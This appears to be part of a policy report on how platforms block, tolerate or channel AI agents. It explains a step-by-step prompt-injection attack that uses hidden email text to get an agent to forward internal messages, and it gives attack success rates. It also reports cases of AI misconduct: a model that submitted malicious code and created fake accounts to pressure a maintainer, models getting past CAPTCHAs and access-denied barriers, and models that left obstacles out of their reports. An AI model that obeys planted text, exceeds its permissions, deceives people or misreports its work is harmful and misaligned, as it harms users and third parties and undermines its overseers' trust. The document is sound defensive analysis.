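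Apple offered Beeper Mini no official way to connect to iMessage. The app, released on December 5, 2023, let people with Android phones send iMessages, which Apple reserves for its own devices. Beeper had worked out how an Apple device registers with the iMessage servers and imitated it. Apple blocked the app within three days, saying it had stopped techniques that used "fake credentials" and put users' privacy at risk. Beeper restored access several times, but Apple blocked or limited each fix. By the end of the month, Beeper had released a last fix that required access to a Mac or a modified iPhone, and said it would stop trying to get around Apple's blocks.

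An agent maker that loses API access can often go back to operating the website through the user's browser. Beeper couldn't, because Apple has never offered iMessage on the web.

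## How each outcome changes the risks

Whether a platform blocks, tolerates or channels agents affects what can go wrong, as well as which agents people can use. For example, a shopping agent that loses its official access can still shop by going back to the user's browser, but it then has the user's full login, and the shop can't set a spending limit for it. Some of these effects have good evidence behind them, while others are still guesses.

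### From planted text to a harmful action

Prompt injection is possible because the model inside an agent receives the user's request and the page it is reading as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. An example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 involves an inbox. With a browser agent, the attack would go like this:

1. An attacker emails an office worker. Hidden text in the email says to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address.
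2. The worker asks the agent to summarize the inbox.
3. The agent opens the email, and the model receives the hidden text along with the worker's request.
4. If the model takes the hidden text for part of the task, the agent selects the messages and forwards them.
5. The email service sees a logged-in customer forwarding messages, which customers do all the time.

The attacker doesn't have to know anything about the worker and can send the same email to thousands of people. A web page or an advertisement would also work. Anthropic has pointed out that everything a browser agent loads could carry an attack, and that the agent can then click buttons, fill in forms and download files for the attacker.

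### How often attacks succeed

When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without added defenses (Willison, 2025). In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on a newer Anthropic model, which operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. With 200 tries, attackers got through 78.6 percent of the time without defenses and 57.1 percent of the time with them.

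Most of the figures from September 2026, which come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are much lower. Anthropic's added defenses scan incoming text for planted instructions and, in the browser test, also check the agent's actions before it takes them. Gray Swan, a security firm, collected its roughly 1,800 attacks from public competitions.

| Test | Model | Success without added defenses | Success with them |
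|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer by its screen, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding against a stronger attacker, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Gray Swan's collection, within 15 tries | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan's collection, within 15 tries | GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |

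The zero in the first row is probably too optimistic. Anthropic's testers developed those attacks against an older Claude model, and a real attacker would adapt them to the current defenses. The coding figures are probably too pessimistic, because Gray Swan trained its attacking software on the same 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 tries at each, which is more practice than most real attackers get.

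The risk depends heavily on which agent a person uses. In Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's collection, attacks succeeded against most competitors' models between 24 and 53 percent of the time within 15 tries. OpenAI's model improved from 27.0 percent to 8.5 percent in one generation.

Of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 worked on an older Claude model after Anthropic's product had switched to it. The product makes this switch when a filter meant to stop misuse in hacking or biology flags a request, so the filter left users more exposed to browser attacks.

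The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reported a failure rate of zero for another Claude model, and that result also depended on the added defenses. The headline is too hopeful, because the article put the same model's failure rate on Gray Swan's attacks at 2.0 percent within 15 tries. By September, the rate was 4.8 percent on a version of the test with hundreds of new attacks. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

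Outside testers have also kept finding weaknesses in finished products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security firm LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, to ignore their safety rules. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a set of simulated office tasks, includes successful attacks on the leading models of every provider it covers. PromptArmor's business is tracking such attacks, so it has some interest in finding them.

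Gray Swan's attacks worked on Fable 5.1 about 0.1 percent of the time on a single try. Even at that low rate, if a million people's agents each read one such attack, about a thousand would obey it.

A bank that blocks agents protects the money it holds, because an agent tricked by planted text can't open the account. The block doesn't protect the user elsewhere, so the same agent can still be tricked into forwarding the user's email. If the bank tolerates agents, a tricked agent can do anything the bank lets the customer do without a further check.

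A channel doesn't make the model harder to trick, but it can limit the damage. With Britain's recurring payments, for example, the bank enforces a spending cap. Limits help less with information, because an agent allowed to read and send messages can leak a month of them without exceeding its permissions.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. OpenAI tested its models in realistic copies of email, sales and other workplace programs, with ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to confuse. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8 percent of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

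That figure fell to 4.3 percent when OpenAI gave Astra its default rules for when to ask for approval. Data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3 percent without the rules and 4.5 percent with them. A user who approves a purchase can see the price, but one who approves a message may not notice that the attachment contains somebody's salary. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke errors, so agents should do better on ordinary errands.

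Some mistakes come from how developers train the models. Anthropic found that a few of its training exercises had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing login details, and that the behavior spread to other exercises. It removed the exercises that had rewarded guessing from later training. Users may also not learn of every problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

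### Who pays for ten drills

Suppose an agent orders ten drills when its user wanted one. The user can probably return nine, and the shop then pays for handling and perhaps postage. Mistakes are harder to undo when the agent buys something that can't be returned, such as a flight on the wrong day, or sends money to the wrong person.

American law was not written for this, but it seems to leave the user with the loss at first. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software make a binding contract without a person reviewing it. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card, but an agent that the cardholder sent shopping arguably had authority. Similarly, the federal rule on bank transfers generally doesn't protect customers from someone they gave the means of access, until they tell the bank that the permission has ended.

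The user could try to recover the money from the agent's maker, whose terms may disclaim responsibility. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a wasted airfare. How courts will apply these rules to personal agents is still largely unknown.

The dispute is harder to settle if the shop tolerates agents, because its records show only that the customer placed an order. The AI company may have a log of what the user asked for, but the shop has no right to see it without a lawsuit. The banks that blocked Doubao had the same problem.

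In a channel, the platform and the AI company can agree in advance who pays for a loss, as American banks and data aggregators have done for years. A signed record of the user's instructions would help show whether the agent exceeded them. But the user takes no part in that agreement, and the companies could decide to leave the loss with the user. Blocking avoids the question of who pays only if the block works. A customer who uses an agent despite a ban has also broken the platform's terms, which may weaken a request for a refund.

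### What an agent sees and passes on

An agent that works for a customer everywhere can learn both what a shop knows about the customer's purchases and what a bank knows about their income. According to Sacks, Tsinghua University professor Chen Tianhao has warned that people who want convenience are giving one agent information that used to be scattered across many apps. Some of that information belongs to other people, such as the friends in a group chat.

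Browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 through the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one site from reading another's data. An agent can get around this rule in normal use, because it reads one page and then acts on another. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests that University of Washington researchers ran on seven browsers with agents in early 2026. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the agent reveal data from other sites. The browser makers may have since fixed some of these faults, but the danger will remain as long as an agent can read several accounts and be tricked.

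If a platform tolerates an agent, the agent can see everything its user can. The tokens that banks issue to budgeting apps are fairly strong evidence that a channel can limit access more tightly. But a token controls what leaves the bank, while only contracts and privacy law control what the AI company does with the data afterward. Users also have to choose the permissions, usually on a consent screen. Sacks cites the Chinese legal scholar Wang Yuan, who warns that these screens stop working when there are too many of them, because people find them a nuisance.

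A block keeps an agent out of a platform's data only as long as users cooperate, and they often don't, as banks learned from budgeting apps. A user who wants help with a bank statement can also give a chatbot a screenshot of it.

### Fake accounts in a British test

Platforms worry about what thousands of agents could do together, such as writing false reviews or opening fake accounts. Recent evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5.

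In the worst case AISI (2026) described in its October report, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute as saying that the maintainer noticed and rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm. In the same series of tests, an OpenAI model opened accounts at six online services despite CAPTCHA checks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

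The conditions were unusual because AISI had left the internet connection on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that this did not reflect ordinary use (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), and Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the setup. Those points are fair, but they don't explain a finding by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who replayed the scenario in a simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

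This evidence shows that a model can create false identities and use them to pressure someone without specific instructions to do so. It doesn't establish how often personal agents would do this, since reordering groceries is very different from a hacking challenge.

Some people will give such instructions. Anthropic took a version of its September model, removed most of its training to refuse harmful requests, and asked it to run influence campaigns on a simulated social network that banned suspicious accounts. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 on one to stir up social divisions. The versions available to customers refused both tasks. The simulated network had no human users, so the scores don't show that the campaigns would have changed anyone's mind.

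Blocking personal agents would do little against such campaigns, because their operators already break the rules and hide what they are. Agents that identify themselves would lose access. A block would still have some value, because the owner of a fake account loses time or money when the platform closes it.

Under tolerance, abusers could hide among a growing number of harmless agents. A channel might reduce this problem if most honest agents joined it, because a platform could then treat undeclared automation more strictly and cut off any company whose agents misbehaved. This is still conjecture, since no large platform has run such a system for long. Also, when people run an openly available model on their own computers, there is no provider for a platform to complain to.

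### Companies that decide which agents work

Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba all have their own agents and block those of competitors, which is strong evidence that blocks can protect a platform's own business. The companies may also have genuine security reasons for this. But a user who can't bring an outside agent to a platform has to accept whatever the platform's own agent recommends.

Blocks also affect people who want to check what a platform is doing. In 2016, according to the ACLU's brief, ProPublica reporters showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude ethnic groups from seeing their ads. The US government sued Facebook over housing discrimination after almost three years of scrutiny. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its ads with help from volunteers.

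A platform's own reports are a poor substitute for outside research. Meta published a report in which Facebook's most viewed page was an obscure site associated with former football players. The New York Times found that Meta had not released an earlier version, in which the most viewed page was a news story about a death allegedly linked to a COVID-19 vaccine.

Tolerance is better for researchers and for small companies, which don't need anyone's approval to try a new agent. But it doesn't fully prevent concentration. If many people let one agent, such as Muse, choose where they shop, its owner could start charging for recommendations or favoring its partners. There is little evidence yet that this has happened.

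A channel moves the decision to whoever runs it, such as Google on Android or the card networks at checkout. They may use this power fairly, but Twitter and Reddit changed their terms once outside developers had come to depend on their platforms.

Shared systems can also fail for everyone at once. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system caused an outage of several hours that affected ChatGPT, X and many other sites. A modest extrapolation is that if shops relied on one company to verify agents, a similar fault could stop agents from buying almost anywhere.

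### Users who get around a block

Blocking prevents damage by the agents it keeps out, which makes it seem the safest outcome. The main argument against it is that some users will switch to agents that don't identify themselves. If something goes wrong with one of those agents, its actions will appear in the platform's records as an ordinary customer's, and investigators may have no other evidence.

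There is decent evidence that this happens. Banks have found agents in customers' accounts, and Amazon claims that Comet got past its block. An agent may even try to get around a block without anyone asking it to. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers such as access-denied errors in low-stakes office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI switched off its other safeguards for this test, and they would probably have stopped some of these attempts.

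Nobody has published a good estimate of how many users switch to an undeclared agent after a block and how many do the task by hand. The split probably depends on the service. Getting around a website's block may require only a different browser extension, while owners of the first Doubao phone had no practical way to make WeChat accept its agent. The claim that blocking agents makes people less safe overall is conjecture. It would be true only if hidden agents did more harm than the block prevented.

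### People who depend on automation

For some disabled people, doing the task by hand isn't a realistic alternative. Someone with a severe tremor may find a checkout with twenty small buttons exhausting, while an agent can complete it for them from one spoken sentence.

Platforms usually make exceptions by type of software, which leaves out people whose most useful tool is of another type. Android's Advanced Protection Mode, for example, lets screen readers and Braille displays use the accessibility API but blocks password managers and automation tools, according to Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse*. The restriction guards against malware, and people can leave the mode off. But with the mode on, a general agent would be blocked even if its user couldn't operate a phone without it.

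Tolerance suits disabled users best because they don't have to explain themselves to anyone. A channel could make an exception for the person instead of the product, but the user might then have to disclose private information to prove a disability to a shop or a phone maker. Losing a tool would clearly harm the person who uses it, but the number of disabled people who already depend on general AI agents is unknown, so the total effect of a block is hard to estimate.

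### Risks and outcomes compared

In the table, "strong" means several real cases or repeated tests support the claim. "Some" means the support comes from a few cases or from a related field such as banking. "Conjecture" means the claim rests mainly on reasoning.

| Risk | Blocked | Tolerated | Channeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A tricked agent can't act on this service but can still do harm on others (some) | A tricked agent can use the customer's full login (strong) | Limits on spending and access reduce the damage but don't stop the attack (some) |
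| Mistaken or unauthorized actions | Fewer errors on this service, but hidden agents leave poor records (some) | Agents make errors (strong), and the user probably bears the loss first (conjecture) | Contracts and signed records can settle who pays (some) |
| Exposure of private data | The agent can't read the service's data unless users get around the block (some) | The agent can read whatever its user can (strong) | Tokens restrict what the agent reads (strong), but not what its maker does with it later (some) |
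| Large-scale abuse | Stops simple bots and honest agents more reliably than determined abusers (some) | Abusers can hide among harmless agents (conjecture) | The platform can cut off an operator whose agents misbehave (conjecture) |
| Concentration of control | The platform can favor its own agent and shut out researchers (strong) | Newcomers and researchers need no approval (strong), but a popular agent may gain power over shops (conjecture) | Whoever runs the channel can exclude rivals (some), and one fault can stop many agents (conjecture) |
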